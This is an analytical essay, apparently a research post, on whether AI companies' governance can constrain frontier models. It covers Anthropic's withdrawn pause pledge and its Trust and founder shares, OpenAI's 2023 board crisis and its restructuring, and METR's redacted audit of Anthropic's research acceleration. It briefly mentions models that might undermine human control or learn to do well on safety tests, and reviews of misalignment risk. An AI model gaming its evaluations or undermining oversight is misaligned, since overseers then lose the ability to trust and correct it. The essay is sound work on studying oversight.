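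Anthropic had to do little next. At this threshold, it plans to log all its critical AI development work and use AI to search the logs for threats. It also plans to pursue ambitious security research, test its models' behaviour more systematically, and report on all of this, subject to outside review. It had started some of the security research and finished the jailbreak system before the announcement.

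The duties that apply to a "highly capable" model may not have begun. The day before the announcement, Anthropic wrote that it did not think Claude Mythos 5.2, then its newest model, had met the threshold, though it was uncertain. If only expected future models meet the threshold, Anthropic could argue that it does not yet have to submit a heavily redacted Risk Report to outside reviewers unless the Trust asks it to. Its pledge to delay when it is in the lead covers models that it will "imminently develop", but only if no competitor will soon have one. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said that the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so this pledge would seldom apply.

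Under the old policy, the consequences could have been far greater. Williams and Freund note that version 3's threshold was based on Anthropic's definition of its highest old threshold for automated research. Karnofsky believed that crossing the old threshold would have required Anthropic to pause or slow down, because it would not have had the safeguards in time. Anyone who relied on the pledge in 2023 was counting on it for a moment much like November 2026, but Anthropic had withdrawn it by then.

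An outsider should therefore rely on an amendable promise only while the company is likely to want to keep it, or until somebody with different interests gains a say in changing it. Such a promise still has some value. Anthropic's pledge shaped its work for more than two years, and because the company withdrew it openly, people had almost nine months to stop relying on it before it would have mattered, whereas a quiet breach in November would have given them no warning.

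The withdrawal does not show that Anthropic would have broken the old pledge had it stayed in force. Anthropic might have paused, or it might have properly used the exception for competitors, since Google was also reporting early signs of AI that improves itself. The case also does not settle whether a pause would have made anyone safer. It is little evidence about promises with a stricter amendment rule, because Anthropic never gave anyone outside its board the power to refuse a change.

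### A delay without a pledge

On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its security and alignment. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), the company has also paused general releases of new frontier models until it gets better at spotting misuse. Amodei said no incident had prompted the training delay, and that he would extend it if progress by January was not good enough. He did not present the delay as an RSP requirement.

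People who judge companies by their leaders can reasonably count this in Anthropic's favour, since the company delayed a valuable model when no rule forced it to, and Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in such a close race. But the delay would have been hard to predict. A month earlier, Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, had concluded from the company's filing that, apart from admitting outside evaluators, it would slow down only if the whole industry did. Anthropic can also end the delay whenever it likes, because it has not committed to it.

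The policy may soon change again. Anthropic is considering an update to keep humans in control of AI development, according to UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold*. In early November, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish promised a report within weeks on where the company stood against the RSP, as quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). The report had apparently not appeared a month later.

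Meanwhile, Anthropic has adopted a waiting period. A new model that advances the frontier is not allowed to help with research on future models for its first 14 days, except for safety work. Amodei wants Congress to make every leading developer wait 60 to 90 days. The difference gives a rough idea of how much more restraint Anthropic would accept if the law also bound its competitors.

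## Whether boards and trusts hold under pressure

Anthropic's board did not need the Long-Term Benefit Trust's consent to withdraw the pledge to pause. But the Trust has the right to elect most of the board, so on paper the trustees could have replaced the directors who approved the change. OpenAI's nonprofit board once had even more power over the company. It dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, but he was back within five days.

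A company's legal documents give somebody formal control. Actual control is the ability to get a decision carried out when other people resist it. Outsiders who rely on a board or a trust need it to have both, but the documents are evidence only of formal control.

### Five days at OpenAI

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit and added a for-profit subsidiary in 2019 to raise money. The nonprofit's directors controlled the subsidiary and could hire or fire its chief executive. They had no duty to increase profits for shareholders, and Altman had helped design the structure that way, according to TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI's Mistakes*. OpenAI capped investors' returns and advised them to view their money "in the spirit of a donation". Microsoft had committed about $13 billion but had no board seat or vote.

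On Friday 17 November 2023, four of OpenAI's six directors dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with them. The four were Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, and three outsiders, Adam D'Angelo, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley. Nobody had the legal power to overrule them. By Monday, Microsoft had offered jobs to Altman and any colleagues who followed him, and nearly all of OpenAI's 770 employees, including Sutskever, had signed a letter threatening to leave. Late on Tuesday, the board agreed to reinstate Altman. Of the four directors who had dismissed him, only D'Angelo kept his seat.

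TIME attributes the reversal to pressure from Microsoft, venture capitalists and OpenAI's own staff. Microsoft supplied the computing power and had a licence to use OpenAI's technology, so it could have continued the work without OpenAI. The employees knew how to build the models. They also owned shares in a company worth more than $80 billion, and many were about to sell some of them. The directors could have kept Altman out, but they would then have controlled a company with almost no staff. According to the employees' letter, the directors had said that destroying the company "would be consistent with the mission". Even if that was right in principle, the employees would have carried on the same work at Microsoft, where the nonprofit had no say.

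This weakness had built up gradually. Giving employees shares helped OpenAI recruit, but each grant added to the number of people who would lose money if the board put the mission first.

The crisis is weak evidence about whether a board can stop a dangerous model, though many people remember it as a defeat for safety. The new board hired a law firm to review the dismissal. According to the summary OpenAI published in March 2024, the old board acted because its trust in Altman had broken down, not because of concerns about product safety or the pace of development. OpenAI published only that summary, and the people who commissioned the review owed their seats to the settlement. But some of the former directors have since testified in court that Altman misled them, which fits the finding about trust. A board will find it hard to supervise anything, including safety, if it cannot believe what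 its chief executive reports.

The directors also handled the dismissal badly. They gave Microsoft almost no warning, told the public very little about their reasons, and went through two interim chief executives in three days. A board with a successor ready and evidence to show the staff might have done better. So the episode shows that formal control can fail within days, but not that it always will.

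Jesse Fried, a law professor at Harvard, is harsher. He and Idan Reiter have written a paper on "mission guardians", people with the power to override investors to protect a company's purpose. Gioino (2026), in *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto*, reports Fried's view that OpenAI's guardians achieved the opposite of what they wanted. The directors thought Altman could not be trusted to run a safe company, but he is still there, while they and many of the researchers who worried most about safety have gone. The crisis can hardly explain all of those departures, since some came months later over other disputes, such as how much computing power the safety team received. But the directors plainly weakened their own side on the board.

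### What the 2025 restructuring changed

In December 2024, OpenAI proposed a new structure in which the nonprofit would give up control of the business. The attorneys general of Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, and California, where it has its headquarters, supervise charities. After talks with them, OpenAI announced in May 2025 that the nonprofit would stay in control. It completed the restructuring that October, when the business became a public benefit corporation and the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept a stake of about 26%.

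Delaware's attorney general issued a statement of no objection, and California's signed a memorandum of understanding with the company. Their main terms are:

- The Foundation alone appoints the company's directors, and it can remove them.
- On questions of safety and security, those directors must consider only the mission, and not shareholders' financial interests.
- The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can require safeguards, up to halting the release of a model, even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow the release.
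- The committee's chair may not sit on the company's board, but can attend its meetings and see the same information.
- Within a year, at least two of the Foundation's directors, including that chair, must not be directors of the company.
- The company must give advance notice of significant changes to its governance.

The power to halt a release is an improvement on what OpenAI's old board had. In 2023 the directors' strongest option was to dismiss the chief executive, which put all employees' jobs and shares at risk. A committee that delays one model for a month puts far less at risk, so employees have less reason to revolt. The terms also give a role to two state officials, neither of whom owns shares in the company.

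The difficulty is that most of the people who would use these powers also sit on the company's board. When the restructuring took effect, the only Foundation director who did not was Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University who chairs the safety committee. Nearly every Foundation director still held both positions in June 2026, according to Gioino. The Foundation's ultimate power is to dismiss the company's directors, but its own directors would mostly have to dismiss themselves. The safety committee had four members in late 2025, and only Kolter was outside the company's board. If it decides by majority, he needs the support of two members who also answer for the company's commercial success. The Foundation also has a financial interest in the company, since its stake was worth about $130 billion at the time and pays for its charitable work.

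Kolter told the Associated Press in November 2025 that the committee could ask for a release to wait until certain safeguards were in place. He declined to say whether it had ever done so, because its proceedings are confidential. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether the committee has delayed several models or never objected to any.

Gioino's claim that Altman selected the current board himself is probably too strong, because D'Angelo had voted to dismiss him and the first members of the new board were a compromise between the two sides. But directors who joined after November 2023 all knew what had happened to their predecessors.

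Fried thinks the Foundation's directors are no more constrained than the directors were in 2023. He does not expect the present directors to do "anything crazy", but he thinks their successors might one day do great damage to investors. People who worry about safety usually fear almost the reverse, that the present directors will do nothing at all. The two worries are compatible, because the directors have enormous formal power and, as far as anyone can see, little inclination to use it against the company.

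Elon Musk, who co-founded the OpenAI nonprofit and gave it tens of millions of dollars, sued over its change of direction, arguing that its leaders had betrayed its charitable purpose. A federal jury ruled against him on 18 May 2026, so the restructuring stands, and the attorneys general remain the outsiders best placed to enforce its terms. They could also agree to loosen them. Fried told Gioino that he would not be surprised if OpenAI asked them to, should its structure make it hard to sell shares to the public at a good price. OpenAI would at least have to persuade someone outside the company, which Anthropic did not have to do when it rewrote its policy.

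### The Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic's founders had all worked at OpenAI, and Dario Amodei had written most of OpenAI's charter. They wanted some protection for their mission without giving a nonprofit full control, so they set up an ordinary board that answers to shareholders and a separate trust that elects some of its members. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes five financially disinterested trustees with backgrounds in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise. They hold a special class of stock, Class T, which is worth almost nothing but lets them elect directors. The trustees serve one-year terms and choose their own successors. They could elect one of five directors in late 2023, and their share grew in stages to a majority.

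During the OpenAI crisis, Anthropic's investors and customers kept asking its general counsel, Brian Israel, whether the same thing could happen there. He told them it could not. A spokesperson told TheWrap (*After OpenAI's Chaos, Anthropic Has An Opportunity*) that the Trust could not remove the chief executive or any other employee, even once it had elected most of the board. Gillian Hadfield, a law professor who had spoken with Anthropic while it was designing the Trust, thought something similar could happen. She seems to have been right about the law. A board can normally dismiss a chief executive, so trustees who elect most of the board could have the chief executive removed if the directors they elected agreed.

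Anthropic also allowed a large enough majority of stockholders to overrule the trustees. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023), written by lawyers who helped to design the Trust, explains that the required majority grows over time because the company will need a firmer commitment as its technology becomes more powerful. The lawyers also wrote that Anthropic regarded the Trust as "a kind of modest experiment". An experiment needs a way to correct mistakes, and the rising majority would make them harder to correct as the stakes increased.

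However, Anthropic did not publish the terms. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, a post on a forum for effective altruists, objected that stockholders could apparently overrule, change or abolish the Trust, and that Anthropic had not shown that the trustees could do anything stockholders disliked. Outsiders could not tell from Anthropic's description what share of votes it took to overrule the trustees, and the Trust's power depended heavily on that number. Suppose the founders and friendly investors held 80% of the votes. If it took 75% to overrule the trustees, the Trust could do only what this group allowed. If it took 90%, the group would need help from shareholders who might side with the trustees.

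Fried calls the same clause a "kill switch" and thinks it makes the arrangement workable. He expects trustees who want to keep their positions to back off if investors strongly object, so they can change the company's direction only a little. His prediction largely matches the forum post's, but they differ on whether this behavior is a defect, because Fried's main concern is investors and the post's is safety.

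The trustees' choice of directors is the best public evidence of how they understand their job. In May 2025 they appointed Reed Hastings, the co-founder of Netflix, who had served on the boards of Facebook and Microsoft. The Trust's chair, Buddy Shah, cited his leadership experience, his philanthropy and his commitment to dealing with AI's effects on society, according to Advanced Television's *Netflix’s Hastings appointed to Anthropic board* (2025). Executives may find a director with his background harder to intimidate than a safety researcher, but nothing in that background suggests he would vote to hold back a profitable model. *What could be more topical on the EAF*, a post on the same forum, complained that at least one of the Trust's directors had no visible interest in catastrophic risk. After reading the company's 2026 filing, Mowshowitz judged that the Trust still looks like a body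 for good governance, not for AI safety.

### The founders' share

Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq exchange on 19 November 2026. It had sold them at $83 each, which valued the company at about $1.1 trillion, or $1.5 trillion counting shares it has yet to issue, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). The sale brought in a large number of owners who had bought for profit and had never met the founders. To prepare for them, Anthropic rearranged its shares into five classes:

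| Class | Holder | Votes | Financial stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, founders and others | One per share, together 49.9% on general matters | Yes |
| F | A company owned by the seven founders | 50.1% on general matters, including the directors whom the Trust does not elect | None |
| T | The Trust | Elects and removes four of the seven directors | Almost none |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Limited matters only | None |
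| N | Mainly business partners such as Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires | Yes |

The founders' share was a late addition to Anthropic's filing. The Legal 500's *The Growth Equity Docket, No. 7* (2026) compares the filing's seven drafts. In the first, the Trust elected most of the board and the founders had no special vote. A later draft gave them a single share with 50.1% of the vote on everything put to stockholders, however many new shares the company sells. Each founder has one vote on how to use the share, so any four of the seven can decide, as Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* points out. If they cannot agree, the share votes in proportion to the other stockholders' votes. The founders together own only about 10% of the company, according to The Korea Times' *Anthropic tops SpaceX with record $2 trillion Nasdaq debut* (2026).

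The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* reports that Anthropic justified its founders' control by calling them "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". The founders have pledged to give away 80% of their equity. Their control has no fixed end date, but Fortune reported in October that it lapses if fewer than three of them remain in their joint company for 90 days. The board would then divide into three groups with staggered three-year terms, which would slow any takeover, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*.

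On most accounts, the Trust elects four of the board's seven directors and stockholders elect the other three. The founders always win the stockholder vote if they stay united. But Mowshowitz warns that one of the Trust's seats is "trickier" than the rest. The Trust needs all four of its seats for a majority, so if the founders had any say over who fills that one, the Trust could no longer count on control of the board.

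Mowshowitz also concludes that the founders can overrule the Trust if the employees support them. The employees' special votes come almost entirely from those who have pledged shares to charity, roughly in proportion to their pledges. These may be the staff who care most about the mission, which could make them a better check than ordinary investors, although they also chose to work for the founders.

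This is quite different from the arrangement Fried described in June, when he expected investors to restrain the trustees. If the founders' 50.1% counts in a vote to overrule the Trust, that power would have passed from outside investors to the founders, whom the Trust is supposed to check. Outside investors could not reach even a simple majority without them. If the vote required two-thirds, for example, the founders would need only about a third of the remaining votes.

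In *What should I say publicly about accountability*, a forum post about a planned newspaper article, a business ethics professor called Anthropic's Trust "the best mechanism we have left" for holding founders to their stated mission, but added that this was faint praise. The professor argued that Anthropic should keep the Trust's full powers because founder control might in effect surpass them.

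The trustees' part in the change is hard to interpret because outsiders cannot infer motives from the result. Delaware law requires a board to approve a change to a company's charter before stockholders vote on it, so directors elected by the Trust probably agreed to the founders' share. They may have thought the mission was safer with the founders than with investors who want a higher share price, a reasonable view that many of Anthropic's supporters hold. Or they may have wanted to avoid a fight with the founders just before the largest share sale in history.

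A smaller concession concerned the committee that nominates directors. Nasdaq doesn't require this committee to be independent at a company with a controlling holder. Anthropic used this exemption to put its president, Daniela Amodei, on the committee, so an executive the board supervises now helps choose some of the board's members.

### If the trustees wanted to stop a release

Suppose Anthropic has finished a model that the trustees consider too dangerous to release, and all seven founders want to release it in two weeks. The trustees cannot give orders to anyone at the company. The Responsible Scaling Policy lets them demand an outside review and, in some cases, withhold approval of a Risk Report. But Anthropic could avoid needing that approval by basing its argument on something other than competitors' risks, and the board could amend the policy. So the trustees would have to persuade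 the board to stop the release.

If the three other directors support the release, all four of the Trust's directors must vote against it to block it. They are not obliged to do what the trustees want. As directors of a public benefit corporation, they must weigh stockholders' interests alongside the public's, and they may read the evidence differently from the trustees. If each of them independently has an 80% chance of agreeing with the trustees, all four will agree only 41% of the time, or 81% of the time if each has a 95% chance. Real directors talk to one another, so their votes would not be independent, but a single dissent would still let the release go ahead. If the "trickier" seat went to somebody who sided with the founders, the trustees would lose by four votes to three even if their other directors all voted with them.

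The trustees can remove a director who disagrees and elect another, as Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* confirms. But they would have only two weeks to find somebody willing to join the board of a trillion-dollar company during a public dispute. People would also assume that the new director had agreed in advance how to vote, which would make the decision easier to attack in court and in the press.

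Suppose all four vote to stop the release. Dario Amodei would have to obey or risk dismissal. The trustees cannot dismiss him themselves, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* explains, but a board can. Four votes may not be enough to dismiss him, since some of the board's decisions require more than a simple majority. If dismissal were one of them, he could ignore the board and keep his job with the support of the other three directors.

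The founders' 50.1% would not help them much at first. In Delaware the board runs a company's business, so stockholders cannot vote to release a model. The founders also cannot remove the Trust's directors in an ordinary vote. They could replace the other three directors, but those three already agree with them. Their best formal move would be a vote to overrule the Trust with the employees' support, which would take time to organise. On the documents alone, united trustees and directors could probably delay a release by some weeks, but the founders could probably overrule them later.

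OpenAI's directors had stronger governing documents than these and still lost within five days, so informal pressures probably matter more. Anthropic's founders could threaten to leave together. If enough of them also left their joint company, their special vote would lapse and the Trust would have more formal control of Anthropic than ever, but the company might be losing its best researchers. OpenAI's directors faced this problem in 2023, when they could keep their authority only by losing most of the company's employees.

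Anthropic's financial commitments would add to the pressure. It has agreed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, mostly for computing, and owes $69.8 billion of that within twelve months. That is about $17.5 billion a quarter, slightly more than its revenue in the third quarter of 2026. It also had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, so it could afford to hold back one model for a few months. An indefinite halt would be harder to sustain, since investors and suppliers expect new models to pay for the computing. Amazon and Google each own more than $100 billion of Anthropic's stock, and both supply it with computing power. Their special shares carry no general vote, but they could still apply pressure, as Microsoft did at OpenAI without a vote.

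The employees might or might not support the trustees. Most of them cannot sell the bulk of their shares for up to 180 days after the listing, so a fall in the price would hurt them. But, as Thomas pointed out on LessWrong, Anthropic employs many people of the kind who quit OpenAI in protest. If the trustees could show them convincing evidence of danger, a good number might refuse to work on the release. OpenAI's directors never found out whether evidence would have persuaded their staff, because they offered so little.

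The trustees would also be asking for less than OpenAI's directors did. Amodei's decision in November to put off a training run suggests that a delay is possible at Anthropic. A trustee who resigned in protest would attract a great deal of attention, and the founders might well accept a month's wait to avoid that. The trustees seem to have a reasonable chance of getting a short delay if they have good evidence for it, but a poor chance of stopping a profitable model for a year if the founders and most of the staff oppose them.

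The two companies have arranged their guardians in nearly opposite ways:

| Question | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Who elects the company's directors? | The Foundation elects all of them | The Trust elects four of seven, and the founders in effect choose the rest |
| Can the guardians stop a release directly? | Yes, through the safety committee | No, only through the directors they elect |
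| Are the guardians separate from the company's board? | Hardly, because most sit on both boards | Yes |
| Who could weaken their powers? | The company, with the attorneys general's agreement | The founders and employees together |

The people who oversee OpenAI have stronger powers than Anthropic's trustees, but they would mostly be overruling themselves. Anthropic's trustees are more independent but have to act through other people. A trust as independent as Anthropic's, with power as direct as the OpenAI committee's, would be more reliable than either, but neither company has set one up yet.

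### Powers that nobody has used

There is no public record of Anthropic's trustees opposing the founders. Supporters of the Trust can reply that its power may work without being used, because founders who expect the trustees to object will drop a plan before it reaches the board. Outsiders would then see no conflict even if the Trust had a lot of influence. Fried applies the same reasoning to the trustees when he predicts that they will back off for fear of the kill switch.

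A backstop may also exist for circumstances that have not yet arisen. Today's founders say they share the Trust's aims, and if they do, they and the Trust may have little to disagree about. The Trust would matter most after the founders had left, their special vote had lapsed, and executives nobody now knows were running the company. A lack of conflict today would therefore not show that the Trust is worthless.

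Insurance companies pay claims every day, so customers can find out how they behave, but there is no such record of how a trust treats a trillion-dollar company's founders. A powerless Trust would also produce no visible conflict, so a peaceful record is weak evidence, and it slightly suggests that the Trust is powerless. Suppose a strong trust has a 90% chance of getting through a year without a public dispute, and a powerless one always does. After five quiet years, someone who began by thinking the two equally likely should put the chance that the Trust is powerless at about 63%.

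Any tensions between Ben & Jerry's and its owner stayed private for much longer. When the consumer goods company Unilever bought the ice cream maker in 2000, it agreed to a board of independent directors who chose their own successors and could override Unilever to protect the brand's social mission. In 2021 the directors announced, against Unilever's wishes, that they would not renew the licence of the company that sold Ben & Jerry's in Israel. Boycotts and lawsuits followed, and seven American states withdrew pension money. In 2022 Unilever bypassed the directors and gave the Israeli licensee permanent rights, which they had tried to prevent. Unilever later spun off its ice cream business.

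Fried and Reiter treat this as a spectacular failure, and Gioino reports that Unilever lost between $20 billion and $26 billion in market value in the months after the announcement. Much of that loss may have had other causes, including an unpopular bid for a large healthcare business. For anyone deciding whether to rely on a guardian, the history of the directors' power is more useful than the size of the loss. That power had looked secure for twenty years, and its limits became clear only when the directors used it for something expensive.

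Ben & Jerry's was one brand inside a large group, and its owner could sell it or work around it. A frontier AI company cannot easily sell the part its guardians object to. Fried counts only three companies that have ever given guardians this kind of power over investors, so there is little evidence of how often it works. He thinks others might copy Anthropic's structure if it works for 10 or 15 years. AI companies may have to make their most dangerous decisions well before then.

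Smaller tests could come sooner. The trustees could publish how often they have asked for an outside review, and whether the company changed anything as a result. They could elect a director with a record of holding back products, or refuse to approve a Risk Report they found unconvincing. OpenAI's committee could report after a year or so which releases it had delayed, without giving away security details. These steps would show that the trustees and the committee receive the information they need, that they sometimes disagree with the company, and that the company complies when they do. They would not show what happens when hundreds of billions of dollars are at stake.

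Trustees may have good reason to avoid a bigger test. After November 2023, everybody at OpenAI knew that the staff and Microsoft could defeat the board, and any later director considering dismissing Altman would have to take that into account. If Anthropic's trustees opposed the founders and lost, they would be weaker in every later dispute, so they might sensibly save their authority for a case they were sure of winning. The founders can work this out too, which gives them more freedom in all the other cases.

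## Whether outsiders can check what a company says

Trustees and safety committees depend on the evidence that executives give them, and people outside the company see much less. Suppose a company claims that its safeguards block 99% of requests for help with biological weapons. A member of the public can try a few requests before the company closes the account. Only someone with access to the company's logs can count the failures, and the count is useful to others only if that person wants to find failures and is free to publish them. So whether outsiders can check a claim depends on what evidence the checker sees, who chooses and pays them, and who decides what they may publish.

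### Proposals for verifying companies' claims

By 2020, many AI developers had published ethical principles, but outsiders could rarely tell whether anyone followed them. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020), by Miles Brundage, then a researcher at OpenAI, and 58 co-authors, proposed ten remedies. They ranged from rewards for people who find flaws to more precise measurement of the computing power used for a model. *Filling gaps in trustworthy development of AI* (2021), by Avin, Belfield and colleagues, including Brundage, updated the proposals.

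Avin and colleagues suggested that an auditor could see information the company could not publish, and then either vouch for the company's claims or release a summary of the information. Developers would first have to keep standard records for auditors to check, such as where they got their training data and what their risk assessments found. The researchers warned that audits would add to trust only if auditors had strong incentives to report accurately and failing an audit had real consequences. Their proposals mostly did not address developers' motives, although they thought some kinds of trust depend on those motives.

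Brundage later left OpenAI and founded AVERI, a nonprofit that promotes audits of the leading AI companies. In January 2026, he and a large group of co-authors published *Frontier AI Auditing*. The paper calls for auditors to have deep access to confidential information and to examine a company's practices as well as its models. It also proposes four AI Assurance Levels, which describe how much confidence an audit justifies. At the first level, auditors examine particular systems for a limited time. At the fourth, they check continuously, using methods that should work even if the company is trying to deceive them. Without such a scale, a company could say it had been audited whether the auditors had made a short visit or inspected it permanently. The paper recommends the first level as a baseline and the second as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers.

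Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, thinks much of this discussion is premature. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026), she argues that AI companies rarely make structured claims about risk that anyone could cleanly verify or falsify. There is also no settled way to measure whether a model might try to undermine human control, and good results may only show that a model has learned to do well on the tests. An auditor can confirm that a company ran a test, but that doesn't make a poor test more informative.

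### Who chooses and pays the auditor

The best evidence on auditors' incentives comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, which required many industrial plants to hire private auditors to measure their pollution and report it to the state regulator. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor, so an auditor who reported a violation risked losing a customer.

Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan tested a different arrangement with 473 plants over two years, and reported the results in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). For about half of the plants, they assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a common pool. Independent engineers repeated a random sample of the auditors' measurements. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their reports were accurate. The other plants went on hiring their own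 auditors.

Under the old system, auditors reported that about 7% of plants exceeded the particulate limit, while the engineers found that 59% did. Many of the false readings fell just below the limit. Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied. Auditors who worked for both groups of plants were more honest about the plants the researchers had assigned to them. This is good evidence that structures can matter more than character.

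The plants then reduced their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average, roughly a fifth of the usual variation between plants. The worst polluters made the largest cuts. An honest report posed the greatest risk to them because the regulator could close them.

The researchers introduced random assignment, the common pool and the rechecks together, so the experiment cannot show how much each contributed. A chimney is also much easier to check than an AI company, because particulates have a legal limit and a unit of measurement, and an engineer can measure them again the next day. Few organisations can evaluate a frontier AI model, so random assignment would achieve less than it did in Gujarat. Paying evaluators from a common pool and rechecking their work at random would be easier to copy.

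### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR's work at Anthropic in 2026 is probably the closest outsiders have publicly come to auditing a frontier AI company. From 12 August to 29 October, METR studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. The work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff and included about fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR saw benchmark scores for unreleased models and data on training, headcount and staff surveys. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, notes that METR did not ask to try the unreleased models. Anthropic could decline requests, and in a few cases it withheld information it considered too sensitive.

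METR's funding avoids the main problem in the Gujarat audits. METR relies on donations, and in August it announced about $71 million in new commitments over six months. It took no payment from Anthropic for the assessment, although it accepted free use of Anthropic's models. But Anthropic chose METR as its reviewer and can decide whether to invite it back. METR acknowledged that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies. An evaluator that needs access may therefore face much the same pressure as an auditor who needs fees. METR also disclosed that one team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic. A colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work.

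Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast in October 2026 as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. A true figure of 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised them. The main published evidence is an index that combines scores on many benchmarks. Anthropic's scores on this index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the scores gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. METR guessed, with substantial uncertainty, that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration.

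Outsiders could dispute the benchmark scores but not the rest of the evidence. In *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, Rodriguez describes an objection from the philosopher Toby Ord. Anthropic's Mythos model came from a much larger training run, which usually brings a one-off jump in ability. Allowing for that jump reduces the estimate to about 1.4. The AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris replied that the scores were not METR's main reason for its conclusion, only the part that Anthropic had not redacted. Ord could be right about the published evidence while METR was right about the rate of progress, and readers have no way to find out.

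### The August risk report

METR also compared the public and private versions of the Risk Report that Anthropic published in August. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research a good deal, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The threshold in Anthropic's safety policy was a doubling of the rate of progress. According to Brinsa, the company was less definite in the private version. Its central estimate was just below two, and it thought that estimate was more likely too high than too low, but it added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the private indicators.

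KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes METR's judgement that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring". METR still agreed with Anthropic that the models in use in July posed a low risk of catastrophe. Anthropic's published sentence was consistent with its best estimate of 1.97, which was below the threshold of 2. But it left out how close the estimate was to the threshold and how unsure the company was, and no reader of the public version could have noticed the omission.

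In an earlier review in May, METR examined Anthropic's February argument that there was very little risk of its models causing a catastrophe by automating research. METR found that a staff survey was too small and too crude to support the argument, and that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". It agreed with the conclusion only because other evidence had appeared since, and it expected Anthropic to revise the public report in response. The review was useful even though the conclusion stood, because outsiders learned that Anthropic had based a probably correct conclusion on inadequate evidence.

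### What Anthropic redacted

METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages. Before publication, Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, including important intermediate measurements, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of forecasts and possible bottlenecks. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic described this material as confidential information that could accelerate other developers. METR could tell readers that Anthropic had redacted material and which findings depended on it. METR wrote that the public therefore had to rely on METR's judgement much more than would be ideal.

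Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder in charge of its safety policy, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. In the statement quoted by ETV Bharat, he said the details were removed because they were commercially sensitive and because publishing them risked "handing out a roadmap for others to go faster", which would make the danger worse. The second reason is good if the details would help competitors. But Anthropic alone decided what to remove, and readers cannot tell which reason applied to which passage.

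Anthropic also dropped one check midway through the project, before METR had reached any conclusion. METR had planned to examine how the company divided its computing power between safety and making models more capable. OpenAI's promise to its superalignment team failed partly because nobody outside the company could examine the same kind of figure.

### Options for confidential review

Some secrecy is justified, since the results of a weapons test, for example, could help a terrorist. Sharing secrets with a reviewer also carries risks. METR reported in August 2026 that attackers had stolen one of its access keys in March and probed its systems in May, trying and failing to reach internal data. METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive but called both incidents near-misses.

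Anthropic has allowed METR to publish on very different terms. For example, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) covered the danger of models pursuing goals that nobody intended. It was based only on the company's internal report, and Anthropic could have blocked it.

| METR's work | Evidence it could use | Anthropic's control over publication |
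|---|---|---|
| Review of the misalignment section, October 2026 | The internal report | Could veto or redact the review, but made no redactions |
| Assessment of faster research, November 2026 | Eleven weeks of data and interviews | Could redact anything not already public, and removed a great deal |
| Embedded team, announced in October 2026 | Access close to an employee's | No veto, and redactions only in narrow categories |

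The embedded team has six METR staff with company laptops, office space and access to internal tools. The material Anthropic may still redact includes customer data, legally privileged information and certain details of model architecture, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that METR may say publicly what kind of material Anthropic removed and whether METR agrees. Anthropic has also created two lower tiers of evaluator. Evaluators in the middle tier see less but may publish without permission, while those in the bottom tier do narrow reviews and need permission to publish.

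McCandlish said the November assessment was separate from this arrangement and began well before it. It is unclear whether the new terms would have allowed the same redactions. An estimate of algorithmic progress is not obviously a detail of model architecture, though a company's lawyers might argue that it is. METR's first major report from the embedded team should show how narrow the categories are in practice.

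In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic writes that evaluators should not own shares in the company or depend on it financially. It also compares the arrangement to regulators' practice of placing inspectors permanently in large banks. Jacob Krell, a security consultant quoted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, thought this comparison counted against Anthropic, because large banks get whole teams of examiners. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," he said. More fundamentally, a bank cannot make its examiners leave, whereas Anthropic can presumably end METR's access, and METR has no legal power to keep it.

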